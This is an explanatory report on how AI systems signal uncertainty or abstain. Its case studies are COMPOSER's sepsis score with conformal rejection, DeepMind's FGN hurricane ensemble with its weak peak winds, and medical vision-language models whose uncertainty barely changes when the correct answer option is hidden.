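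5. If either p-value is above 0.05, a second network calculates the risk of sepsis. If neither is, the patient is indeterminate for that hour and gets no score.

Suppose each set holds 1,000 examples. If 30 of the septic examples and 40 of the others are at least as unusual as the new patient, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.04, and the system withholds the score. If 120 of the others were at least as unusual, the second p-value would be 0.12 and the system would give a score, which could still be high.

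This test detects only unfamiliar inputs. A patient who resembles the stored examples gets a score even if the risk is close to 50% or the network is confidently wrong.

A hospital also can't infer from the 0.05 threshold how often the system will abstain. If new septic patients were exchangeable with the stored ones, the system would reject at most about 5% of their hours. But the developers selected the stored examples using limits on missing data and prediction error, and they tuned those limits with extra weight on catching sepsis. Depending on the patient group, the system rejected 6.5% to 13.9% of septic hours and 13.6% to 27.8% of non-septic hours.

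### False alarms and missed cases

Shashikumar and colleagues trained COMPOSER on San Diego patients and tested it there and at Emory University Hospital, using records from 515,720 patients in all. The table compares COMPOSER with an ordinary neural network on the Emory patients.

| Measure | Intensive care: COMPOSER | Intensive care: ordinary network | Emergency: COMPOSER | Emergency: ordinary network |
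|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.043 | 0.296 | 0.038 | 0.172 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 24.3% | 23.0% | 13.4% | 13.0% |
| AUC | 0.925 | 0.910 | 0.938 | 0.910 |

In a 20-bed intensive-care unit, this would cut false alarms from about six an hour to fewer than one. However, the first two rows are hard to reconcile. If false alarms fall by 85% and the share of alarms that are correct barely changes, the number of correct alarms must fall by almost as much, yet Shashikumar and colleagues set their thresholds for a sensitivity of 80%. They may have counted alarms differently for the two measures, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

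The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of abstention, because the ordinary network had a different design and lacked the layer that discounts old measurements. A direct test would run COMPOSER with and without the rejection step at the same sensitivity.

COMPOSER missed fewer than 10% of septic patients in each of the six groups. In intensive care, about 8% got no alarm. Across the groups, a median of 1.1% of septic patients had every septic hour rejected. Most of the missed patients therefore received scores that were too low to trigger an alarm.

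Few of the rejected hours came from septic patients. At typical rates for intensive care, about 30 of every 1,000 patient-hours are septic, and the system would reject about 4 of them and about 250 of the others. About 1.6% of the rejected hours would be septic, compared with 3.5% of the scored ones. This is reassuring on average, but the result depends on how the developers chose the stored examples and may not hold at another hospital.

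### Deaths before and after the alert

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it, all at the two San Diego emergency departments. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient with a high score, an alert appeared. The nurse could answer that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was already under way or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month in total, fewer than two each, and chose to notify a doctor in more than half of cases.

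After the launch, 9.5% of the patients died in hospital. A statistical model based on the earlier period forecast that 11.4% would have died without the alert, with a 95% interval from 9.8% to 13.0%. The estimated reduction was 1.9 percentage points, or about 22 lives. Staff also completed the hospital's checklist of sepsis tests and treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with a forecast of 48.4%.

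More than half of the estimated reduction in deaths comes from the model's forecast that deaths would rise. The actual death rate fell by only 0.8 points from its pre-launch level of 10.3%, and the forecast rise accounts for the other 1.1 points. A rise is plausible because sepsis outcomes are worse in winter and the trial period ran from December to April, but the model had less than two years of earlier data for estimating the seasonal pattern. A simple comparison of death rates before and after the launch gives a 95% interval from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 1.1.

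Boussina and colleagues adjusted for factors including age, severity, other illnesses, COVID-19 and patient numbers. But they had no comparison hospital over the same months, and the launch followed months of preparation that included staff training. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, add that nurses may have responded more diligently because they knew someone was observing them. They also note that deaths fell at only one of the two hospitals, and suggest that patients at the other may have been too ill for earlier treatment to help.

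The definition of sepsis could also have affected the result. A patient counted as septic only if staff had taken a blood culture and given several days of antibiotics, and an alert might encourage both. If the alert brought milder cases into the count, the death rate would fall even if no lives were saved. The number of septic patients rose from about 7.2 a day to 7.9, but their typical severity did not change, which is evidence against this explanation.

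Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to notify a doctor. The alert could plausibly save lives this way, although nurses may have been quickest to report the most obviously ill patients.

Studies of other systems show why a comparison group matters. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a 2025 study of 718,000 patients in four groups of NHS hospitals, found that the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after hospitals introduced sepsis screening tools. After adjustment for existing trends, the reduction was significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced one. Randomised trials give firmer evidence that alerts speed up treatment. In a Thai trial that *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviews, an alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. Randomised evidence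 that alerts reduce deaths is thinner. Boussina and colleagues cite one trial that found a reduction, but it had only 142 patients.

None of this evidence separates the effect of abstention from that of the alert. Boussina and colleagues do not report how many patients were indeterminate or what happened to them. The 2021 rejection rates may not apply to the deployed system, because the team adjusted the algorithm during a silent trial before the launch. The deployed system also monitors more than 150 variables, according to UC San Diego Health (2024), compared with 40 in the original paper.

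### A second look at borderline scores

The main follow-up adds a further check for patients whose predictions are uncertain, but it uses a different kind of uncertainty. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added a language model that reads the doctors' notes when COMPOSER's score is between 0.5 and 0.75. It looks for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it. For scores in this range, the system raises an alarm only if severe sepsis is among the five most likely explanations and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Scores above 0.75 trigger an alarm without this check.

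In a test on new patients in May and June 2024, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, while sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. The counting rule probably exaggerates the gain. For a patient without sepsis, the researchers counted a false alarm only if severe sepsis ranked first, even though a ranking in the top five was enough to trigger an alarm. Nurses never saw the alarms, so the study could not measure any effect on treatment or deaths.

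The language model runs only on borderline scores, so this design doesn't help patients without a COMPOSER score. Yet a doctor's notes might be especially useful for a patient whose measurements look unfamiliar.

Other recent work from San Diego doesn't test abstention. A 2025 study, *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, used COMPOSER scores to sort patients into possible and probable sepsis. UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2026) reports on a language model that gives doctors feedback on their sepsis care. The 2026 report also discloses that three of the researchers behind the 2024 evaluation of COMPOSER hold equity in a digital-health company they co-founded, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

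### The costs of abstention

An abstention saves work only if nobody has to follow it up. A 20-bed intensive-care unit has 480 patient-hours a day, and at COMPOSER's 2021 rates about 120 would be indeterminate. Reviewing them all would take staff far more work than handling the roughly 20 false alarms a day that the system still produced at Emory. The workload can also grow when the patient population changes. Yang and colleagues' system sent 29.4% of patients to a clinician at the original hospital and 38.6% elsewhere.

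If staff don't follow up, the patient loses the benefit of the alert. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that it was unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. In the San Diego emergency departments, an alert appears only for a high score, so nurses see no alert in either case. Because of automation bias, they might take the lack of an alert as reassurance. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest separating patients with too much missing data from the rest, so the system can recommend more tests for them.

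Missing data may make COMPOSER abstain most often when a warning would be most useful. Doctors order fewer tests for patients they don't suspect of having sepsis, and COMPOSER's developers limited how much missing data the stored examples could have. Staff on general wards also measure patients less often than staff in intensive care do. According to the 2021 paper, the algorithm was not optimised for such wards, but HealthITAnalytics reports that the health system later extended it to inpatient units.

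Abstention can also exclude whole groups of patients because they are rare. Suppose people on long-term dialysis make up 3% of each stored set and their records look unlike everyone else's. They will be the most unusual examples in both sets, so a typical new dialysis patient will have a p-value of 0.03 or less and get no score. This could happen even if the network had learned from thousands of dialysis patients and predicted their risk well. Lowering the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.01 would give many of them a score but also let through more faulty records and truly unfamiliar patients.

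The published evaluations of COMPOSER give rejection rates for septic and non-septic hours, but an average of 8% could hide a patient group that the system almost never scores. Before choosing a cut-off, a hospital would need the rejection rate for each major patient group and the number of unscored patients in each who later developed sepsis.

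## Hurricane forecasts from an ensemble of four AI models

Hurricane forecasters find out within days where a storm went and how strong it was, so they can check a model's uncertainty estimates far more often than a hospital can. One model they consult is Google DeepMind's FGN (functional generative network). According to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), FGN represents epistemic uncertainty with four separately trained networks and aleatoric uncertainty with random perturbations within each network. FGN has been very good at predicting where storms will go, but in an independent test its peak winds were too weak and its forecasts were too close together around storms.

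### How four networks make 56 forecasts

Each network has about 180 million adjustable weights. It takes two maps of the world's weather, six hours apart, as input and predicts the map six hours later, on a grid with points about 28 km apart. The software feeds each prediction back into the network, and 60 steps make a 15-day forecast.

To get different forecasts from the same network, the software draws 32 random numbers at every step and uses them to adjust the network's internal calculations. The same 32 numbers affect the whole globe, which helps the weather in neighbouring places vary together. Alet and colleagues treat this variation as aleatoric because the maps leave out fine details that influence what happens next. Each of the four networks makes 14 forecasts, and the 56 forecasts are called the members of the ensemble.

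In training, a network makes two forecasts at a time, and for each quantity at each place it tries to minimize

score = average error of the two forecasts − half the gap between them.

If the true wind is 26 metres per second, forecasts of 20 and 30 have an average error of 5 and a gap of 10, so the score is 0. Forecasts of 20 and 22 also have an average error of 5, but their gap is only 2, so the score is 4. The network therefore learns to spread out its forecasts where it is often wrong, whether the errors come from chaotic weather or from what it hasn't learned. As a result, the part labelled aleatoric probably includes some epistemic uncertainty, much as error appeared as noise in the regression problem.

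Forecasters usually pool the 56 members. If 14 of them send the storm's centre through an area, the forecast gives a 25% chance of that happening. A port that could spend $1 million on preparations to prevent $10 million of damage should prepare when the chance is above 10%, which means six members or more. Alet and colleagues used this kind of rule to compare FGN with GenCast, DeepMind's earlier model. FGN's track probabilities were worth more to users than GenCast's at almost every cost-to-loss ratio where either model was useful.

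The ensemble members sometimes split into clusters that follow different paths. The average track can then run between the clusters, where few members predict the storm will go.

Pooling the members hides how much of the spread comes from disagreement between the networks. Suppose the networks' average landfall points are 0, 20, 20 and 40 km east of a port, and the 14 members of each network have a standard deviation of 60 km. The variance between the networks' averages is 200 km², compared with 3,600 km² within each network. But with so few members, four identical networks would typically show a variance of about 190 km² by chance. The 200 km² is therefore no evidence that the networks disagree. To estimate the epistemic part of the uncertainty for one storm, a forecaster would need many more members from each network.

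It is also unclear how much the four networks contribute. The full model beat a version with one network, but that version was also smaller. During development, one random start produced a network with unstable forecasts. The developers found the fault by checking a year of its forecasts, and they replaced the network.

### Two checks on the spread

The first check is the spread-skill ratio:

spread-skill ratio = typical spread of the members / typical error of their average.

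Suppose an ensemble's average wind forecasts for three storms are wrong by 2, 10 and 14 knots. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, √((4 + 100 + 196)/3) = 10 knots. If the members' forecasts had a standard deviation of 8 knots for each storm, the ratio of standard deviation to typical error is 8/10 = 0.8. The ensemble is overconfident on average if this ratio is below 1 and underconfident if it is above 1.

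Alet and colleagues trained FGN on data up to 2022 and tested it on 2023. They report ratios very close to 1 at every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes). GenCast was slightly less well calibrated over the first five to seven days.

However, these ratios average over the whole globe, and cyclones cover only about 0.5% of it. The ensemble can therefore be seriously overconfident inside cyclones, where people need warnings, even if the global ratio is good. Suppose the ratio is exactly 1 everywhere else, while inside cyclones the typical error is three times as large as elsewhere and the spread only twice as large. The ratio inside cyclones is then 0.67, but the global ratio is still 0.99.

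The second check, the rank histogram, also shows the direction of the errors. Suppose the four members predict winds of 60, 70, 75 and 90 knots, and the true wind is 95. The true wind ranks fifth out of five, above every member. If the ensemble is calibrated, the true wind should take each rank equally often over many forecasts. The table shows invented results for 100 forecasts.

| Ensemble | Truth below all members | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Truth above all members |
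|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Too little spread | 32 | 13 | 10 | 13 | 32 |
| Too much spread | 8 | 24 | 36 | 24 | 8 |
| Too little spread, winds too weak | 26 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 40 |

When the members are too close together, the truth often falls outside their range and the histogram is U-shaped. If the forecast winds are also too weak, the last column is the highest. Both checks measure total spread, so an ensemble could pass them even if its networks' forecasts differed far too little and the random perturbations added the missing spread.

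### An independent test on the storms of 2025

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), from the French research institute INRIA and the insurer AXA, compared FGN with IFS-ENS on 53 storms from 2025 that reached hurricane strength. IFS-ENS is the physics-based ensemble run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Each forecast started about 12 hours before the first recorded wind and ran for 15 days, with 49 members per model. The researchers turned the predicted positions into a probability map and measured the probability at the storm's true position.

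All the models had enough usable tracks to compare for 41 storms. FGN did better than IFS-ENS on about 90% of these. The average scores imply that FGN typically put about 2.5 times as much probability density at the true position as IFS-ENS did. FGN also beat GenCast on 61% of the storms, and it was better than both at placing the strongest winds and lowest pressures.

The position score leaves out members in which the tracking software found no matching storm. On average, these were 21% of FGN's members and 34% of IFS-ENS's. The test also included only storms that formed, so it doesn't show how often either model predicts a storm that never appears. AI ensembles did less well in *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark of 2023 storms. Chalumeau and colleagues note that a US physics-based ensemble gave better track probabilities than the AI ensembles tested there.

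FGN's advantage did not extend to peak winds. At short and intermediate lead times, it tended to underestimate them by about as much as GenCast did, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference. The error shrank at long lead times, but this may be because many storms had faded by then.

The rank histograms for wind show the same problem. FGN's were U-shaped at intermediate lead times and for the strongest wind at each place over the whole forecast. The truth fell outside the range of the members too often, and more often above it than below. IFS-ENS had too much spread. Chalumeau and colleagues plot the size of these errors but give no summary number, so a user could not take a correction from the study. A U shape can also arise when an ensemble's winds are too weak in some places and too strong in others, so too little spread may not be the only problem.

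The reference for peak winds was the European Centre's analysis of current weather, which combines observations with its physics-based model. A forecast can match this analysis and still be wrong about the real winds. In the US National Hurricane Center's verification for 2025, the European Centre's main physics-based model had little or no skill at forecasting storm strength.

### Why the networks may not reveal the weak winds

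FGN's weak winds probably come at least partly from its training data. For 532,000 of its 550,000 training steps, it learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. The last 18,000 steps used the European Centre's operational analyses, which have stronger winds. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN's storms were still closer in strength to those in ERA5 than to those in the operational analyses, but they caution that this resemblance doesn't prove that ERA5 caused the weak winds.

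If the error comes from the training data, all four networks learned from the same weak storms, and disagreement between them cannot reveal it, just as it could not reveal the shared errors in the regression problem. This is an inference from how the networks were trained. Neither study measured how much the networks disagreed about peak winds.

The random perturbations might not help. Each network learns how widely to spread its forecasts by comparing them with the same data, so training is unlikely to teach it to produce winds stronger than those in the data.

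Other AI models may share the error. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models persistently tend to underestimate storm strength. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European Centre's AI model predicted tracks better than its physics-based one in 2025 but had no skill at forecasting intensity. Agreement between two AI models trained on similar reconstructions is therefore weak evidence that a forecast of moderate winds is right.

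A different training set can help. The National Hurricane Center used a separate version of DeepMind's model that predicts storms directly. This version learned from records of nearly 5,000 historical storms as well as from global weather data, according to *WeatherNext*, Google's announcement of its public release. Chalumeau and colleagues did not test this version, so their findings about peak winds may not apply to the forecasts the Center received.

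### What the National Hurricane Center found

The National Hurricane Center issues the official US forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. It first used AI weather models in live forecasting in the 2025 season. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the average of DeepMind's ensemble with the official forecast on the same cases.

| Average error in 2025 | 1 day: official | 1 day: DeepMind | 3 days: official | 3 days: DeepMind | 5 days: official | 5 days: DeepMind |
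|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic position (nautical miles) | 31.1 | 26.4 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 168.5 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific position (nautical miles) | 27.3 | 27.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 111.9 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic peak wind (knots) | 9.3 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific peak wind (knots) | 7.9 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

The model's error for three-day storm positions in the Atlantic was 18% smaller than the official forecast's. On peak winds, it roughly matched the forecasters in the Atlantic and did worse in the eastern Pacific. The forecasters could consult the model, so their forecasts weren't necessarily independent of it. The wind errors also don't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, so they don't show whether this version's winds were still too weak.

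The verification covers only the ensemble's average, so it is good evidence about the model's central forecast but doesn't test whether a wide spread meant a less reliable forecast. The Center builds its best-known display of uncertainty, the forecast cone, from circles large enough to contain two-thirds of its own position errors over the previous five years. In the Atlantic in 2026, the circle has a radius of 95 nautical miles at three days and 200 at five. These sizes reflect forecasters' past errors, including errors that every model shared. However, they are the same for every storm in the region, so the cone doesn't widen when the models disagree.

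Forecasters judge that disagreement themselves. According to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, the models differed widely over Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, partly because the winds steering it were weak. Four days before landfall, the Center still predicted a major hurricane over western Jamaica, with a position error of 11 nautical miles. DeepMind's model predicted Melissa's track best. By drawing on it, forecasters made official forecasts with smaller errors than any model's up to four days ahead.

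In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the National Hurricane Center tested AI models with its partners before using them in operational decisions. He says physics-based and AI models make different kinds of errors, which helps forecasters see the full range of uncertainty. He cites Hurricane Melissa as a success for the AI models but says traditional models did better in other cases.

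The model has continued to do well in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, showing that up to 6 September DeepMind's track forecasts had beaten the official forecasts and all other publicly available models across the Atlantic and Pacific areas he checked. The Center published its verification of 2025 the following March, so its 2026 results will probably appear next spring. In October, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models had first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's had pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

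Google also increased the ensemble from 50 members in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026. If the model gives a scenario a 1% chance, a 50-member ensemble will miss it about 60% of the time, while a 1,000-member ensemble will include it in about ten members. But the extra members only give a more precise estimate of the probabilities the networks have learned. If the networks predict strong winds too rarely, a larger ensemble will reproduce the same error.

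### Why forecasters can catch many of these errors

The Center issues a new forecast for each storm every six hours, covering up to five days. In 2025 it made 240 forecasts for the Atlantic and 298 for the eastern Pacific, and anyone can read how they turned out. By contrast, a hospital that withholds a sepsis score may never find out whether the score would have been right.

The Center also allows for easy and hard seasons by comparing each forecast with a simple baseline that uses only a storm's recent movement and the typical behaviour of past storms:

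skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

For three-day forecasts in the Atlantic, the baseline's error was 293.5 nautical miles and DeepMind's was 66.5, which is 77% lower (a skill of 77%). The official forecast's skill was 72%. A hospital could similarly compare a system with a baseline to tell whether its low error rate reflects a good model or easy cases.

Comparing the ensemble with a physics-based model can reveal an error that all four networks learned from their data, which comparing the networks with each other would miss. The physics-based model solves equations for the atmosphere, so it won't necessarily make the same error. Professional forecasters also know each model's record and can overrule it. A port manager or resident who looks only at DeepMind's ensemble has neither the second model nor the forecasters' judgment.

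Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm often share an error, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. The Atlantic had only 13 named storms in 2025. The five-day comparison used 59 forecasts and left out the season's first two storms because DeepMind's model was not yet available.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Frequent verification helps least with unprecedented storms. Chalumeau and colleagues cite two studies that raised doubts about AI forecasts of extremes. In one of them, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed every cyclone of Category 3 or above from the training data of an earlier AI model, FourCastNet, and then tested it on Category 5 storms. The model could not forecast these storms accurately, although its global weather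 forecasts were about as good as those of a version trained on all the data. A routine check of average accuracy would have missed the problem.

When researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean region from the training data, the model kept some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. So a storm that breaks a local record is less of a problem than one stronger than any in the training data.

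The second study, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), reached the conclusion in its title. Much of this earlier evidence comes from models that give a single forecast, so it doesn't settle how FGN would perform. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN's advantage over IFS-ENS was larger around cyclones than across the globe, which suggests AI models can do well far from ordinary weather. But they didn't select storms for being stronger than those in the training data.

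Melissa doesn't settle the question either. Its 160-knot winds at landfall tied the Atlantic record, so at least one earlier storm had been as strong. Five days before landfall, when Melissa's winds were only 40 knots, the Center officially forecast 125 knots. That forecast was exceptional for such a weak storm, but it was still 35 knots too low.

All four FGN networks would have been trained without examples of an unprecedented storm. They might disagree widely, which would warn forecasters, or they might all predict a storm like the strongest ones in their training data. A forecaster would need to know which happens before treating close agreement as reassurance. Developers could find out by repeating the experiment of Sun and colleagues with four networks and measuring whether the networks disagree more on storms absent from their training data.

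## Medical image questions with no correct option

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in text. A doctor who asks one about a scan may have only the model's own uncertainty to help judge whether the answer is right. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, tested eight measures of uncertainty on twelve such models. When they replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the options is correct", accuracy fell by 12 to 33 percentage points, but in most cases the uncertainty hardly changed.

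### Three ways to read uncertainty from text

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If it answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, the probability of that letter is a measure of confidence. Fazla and colleagues use the negative logarithm of this probability, which rises from 0 at 100% to 0.22 at 80% and 0.69 at 50%. Other versions take the average or the maximum over all the tokens in the answer. These measures need only one run, but some companies don't release their models' probabilities. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, could not get them for OpenAI's GPT-5.

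Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the answers after grouping those with the same meaning. If seven of ten answers choose A, two choose B and one chooses C, the semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. Grouping matters most for free text, where "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" would otherwise count as disagreement. The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. At the temperature of 0.6 that Fazla and colleagues used, a model that gives A a probability of 70% and B 30% would answer A about 80% of the time, so its answers would look more consistent than its probabilities imply.

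The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that the form of the question greatly affects the answer. In scenarios that called for uncertainty, one model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. The stated number can also differ widely from the token probability. On medical questions without a correct answer, LLaMA-3, a small open model, stated an average confidence of 97%, while Tahermazandarani and colleagues calculated an average of 28% from its token probabilities.

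None of these measures is epistemic in the sense used so far. The token probability comes from a single model, and repeated answers are random draws from that model's probabilities, so more answers only give a more precise estimate of the same distribution. Both therefore reflect total uncertainty, as far as the model represents it, and like the size of a conformal prediction set, they don't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Neither does stated confidence, which is generated text. A second-order method would need several plausible models, which takes a lot of compute for models this large.

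### Hiding the correct option

Fazla and colleagues tested twelve models on 1,680 questions from GMAI-MMBench, a large collection of multiple-choice questions about medical images. They used 210 questions for each of eight image types, including MRI scans, X-rays, tissue slides and photographs of the skin and retina. Eleven of the models were open, with 4 to 72 billion weights, and two of these (MedGemma) were built for medicine. The twelfth was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini. Each model answered every question ten times for each of up to four orderings of the options, and the majority answer counted.

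The models answered only 34% to 47% of questions correctly. On 11 of the 12 models, the probability of the chosen letter was the best measure, or tied for best, at separating wrong answers from correct ones. For the largest Qwen model, a wrong answer had higher uncertainty than a correct one 72% of the time. This score was highest for MRI scans, where the model was 69% accurate. For tissue slides and endoscopy images, where it was only 32% to 34% accurate, no measure scored above about 60%. Uncertainty was least useful where the model made the most errors. This pattern comes from only eight image types and was weaker for the MedGemma and Molmo families.

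The researchers then added the option "None of the options is correct." When the correct answer stayed in place, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. When the new option replaced the correct answer, and so became the right choice, accuracy fell sharply. The table shows the effect of the replacement for six of the models, using the probability of the chosen letter to measure uncertainty. The uncertainty scale runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is close to the highest value on a separate set of 1,000 questions.

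| Model | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: correct option hidden | Change in average uncertainty | Error-finding score: original | Error-finding score: correct option hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 31.4% | +2.4 | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 30.7% | +0.6 | 64% | 55% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.4% | 14.9% | +5.5 | 66% | 44% |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3% | 11.7% | 0.0 | 55% | 51% |
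| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39.0% | 13.0% | −0.8 | 67% | 51% |
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 6.4% | +2.1 | 58% | 41% |

A model that recognised that the correct answer was missing could confidently choose "None", so uncertainty did not have to rise on every question. But the twelve models chose a wrong option on 69% to 98% of the questions, and their uncertainty gave little indication of these errors. For eight of them, the error-finding score was below 50%, which means that correct answers tended to have higher uncertainty than wrong ones. A hospital that escalated the most uncertain answers from these eight models would have caught fewer errors than if it had chosen answers at random.

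The largest Qwen model is an apparent exception when uncertainty is measured by agreement between repeated answers. With the correct answer hidden, its uncertainty score rose by 11 points as its accuracy fell by 16, and its calibration error barely increased. But the score rose by 18 points when the researchers kept the correct answer and only added the "None" option, which lowered accuracy by just 7 points. An escalation threshold would therefore have produced more alerts in the easier situation. GPT-4.1-Mini's score rose by 22 points with the correct answer present and by 0.4 with it hidden.

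The test is limited because real clinical questions rarely come with a list of options, and the researchers did not have clinicians check that every question was answerable. They also did not evaluate the model's stated confidence or methods that require retraining the model.

### A failed alarm that still works as a test

Fazla and colleagues also found that, among the answers each model originally got right, the original uncertainty predicted to a degree which would become wrong. For the largest Qwen model, about 80% of the time, an answer that went wrong when "None" was added had started with higher uncertainty than one that stayed right. When the correct option was hidden, the figure was 65%. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the figures were 77% and 63%. Across all combinations of model and measure, answers that went wrong after the correct option was hidden had significantly higher original uncertainty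 in 85 of 96 cases.

The two findings are compatible because an alarm works only if the score crosses a threshold when the model is wrong, while a test of fragility only requires that questions with higher original scores fail more often. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, 50 with an uncertainty of 10 and 50 with an uncertainty of 40, and the hospital escalates any answer with an uncertainty above 60. Hiding the correct option raises every score by 2, and the model now gets 25 of the first group and 35 of the second wrong. All the scores are still below 60, so the hospital receives no alert for any of the 60 errors. The developer can still use the original scores to identify the more fragile group, since the model failed on 70% of the questions with the higher score and 50% of those with the lower one.

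Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, likewise note that a score can be good enough for diagnosing likely errors but not for deciding at run time whether to answer. A developer could use the original scores before deployment to find fragile kinds of question, then exclude them or require a doctor's review. However, anyone with an answer key can hide the correct options and count the collapses directly. The scores would be most useful for new questions without a key, but there the signal is weak. About 60% of the largest Qwen model's correct answers collapsed when the correct option was hidden. Among the answers flagged by the best-ranking measure, about 68% collapsed, averaged over possible cut-offs. Fazla and colleagues say the signal is not yet reliable enough to predict individual collapses.

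### Calibrating over meanings

In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) tries to turn token probabilities into probabilities that a user can act on. In Dixon's example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 45% and "immediate escalation" 15%. With a reworded prompt, the figures are 20% and 40%. The most likely phrase changes, but the two phrases mean the same thing, and their combined probability is 60% both times.

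The method has three steps. First, the user lists the possible states, such as "urgent" and "routine", and decides which phrases express each one, with a separate category for everything else. The software then adds up the probabilities of the phrases for each state. Finally, it adjusts the totals using cases whose right probabilities are known from another source. In the example, the adjustment might change the 60% for "urgent" to 51%. The list and the adjustment must be fixed before the final test.

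Dixon tested the method on two small OpenAI models. On 200 pieces of financial-market commentary, the phrase probabilities indicated the right state 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for probabilities that the same model stated as numbers. In simulations where the true probabilities were known, prediction sets built for 90% coverage contained the truth in 94% of new cases for one model and 90% for the other. The adjustment raised the correlation between the entropy of the phrases and the true uncertainty from almost zero to 0.74.

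Rewording the prompt usually made little difference, but changing the order of the information had a larger effect. When the evidence came before the definitions of the states, the result stayed within the allowed margin in only 71% of cases for one model and 81% for the other.

None of the data came from patients, and Dixon does not claim that the method is suitable for direct medical decisions. Dixon warns that results may not carry over to other populations, prompts or models, and that advertising calibration as proof that a model knows the truth is misleading. Dixon also warns about lists that leave out a clinically important possibility. This is much the same problem as the hidden option, and repeating the measurement would not reveal it, because every repetition would use the same list. Dixon advises users in high-stakes settings to keep expert review, monitor coverage over time and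 have a safe alternative for cases outside the tested range.

### Whether the newest models still fail

The closest test of recent models uses text instead of images. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers is correct" and told the models that the right answer might be missing. A second test removed the description of the patient, so the right choice was "not enough information". A third deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. The table shows how often each model gave a definite answer when it should not have.

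| Model | Correct option hidden | Patient description removed | Half of the message removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 18% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9% | 9% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 13% | 33% |

These models answered 92% to 96% of unaltered questions correctly, so lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain most of the failures. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best with a hidden option and worst with a shortened message, while Claude Opus 4.8 showed nearly the reverse pattern. A hospital therefore can't infer from an exam-style test how a model will handle an incomplete question from a patient. The conversation figures are probably too favourable, because models from other companies graded the answers. On a sample of 50 answers, these graders accepted 66% to 84%, while the stricter of two independent clinicians accepted 52%.

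On a harder set of exam questions, MedMCQA, the four models chose a wrong option 25% to 41% of the time when the correct one was missing. GPT-5, released in 2025, did so 81% of the time in Tahermazandarani and colleagues' test on questions from the same set. Its accuracy fell from 83% to 19%, but its stated confidence fell only from 81% to 69%. Newer models are probably better, but the wording also differed. The alternative GPT-5 could choose was "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which poorly describes a question that gives all the facts but lists no correct answer.

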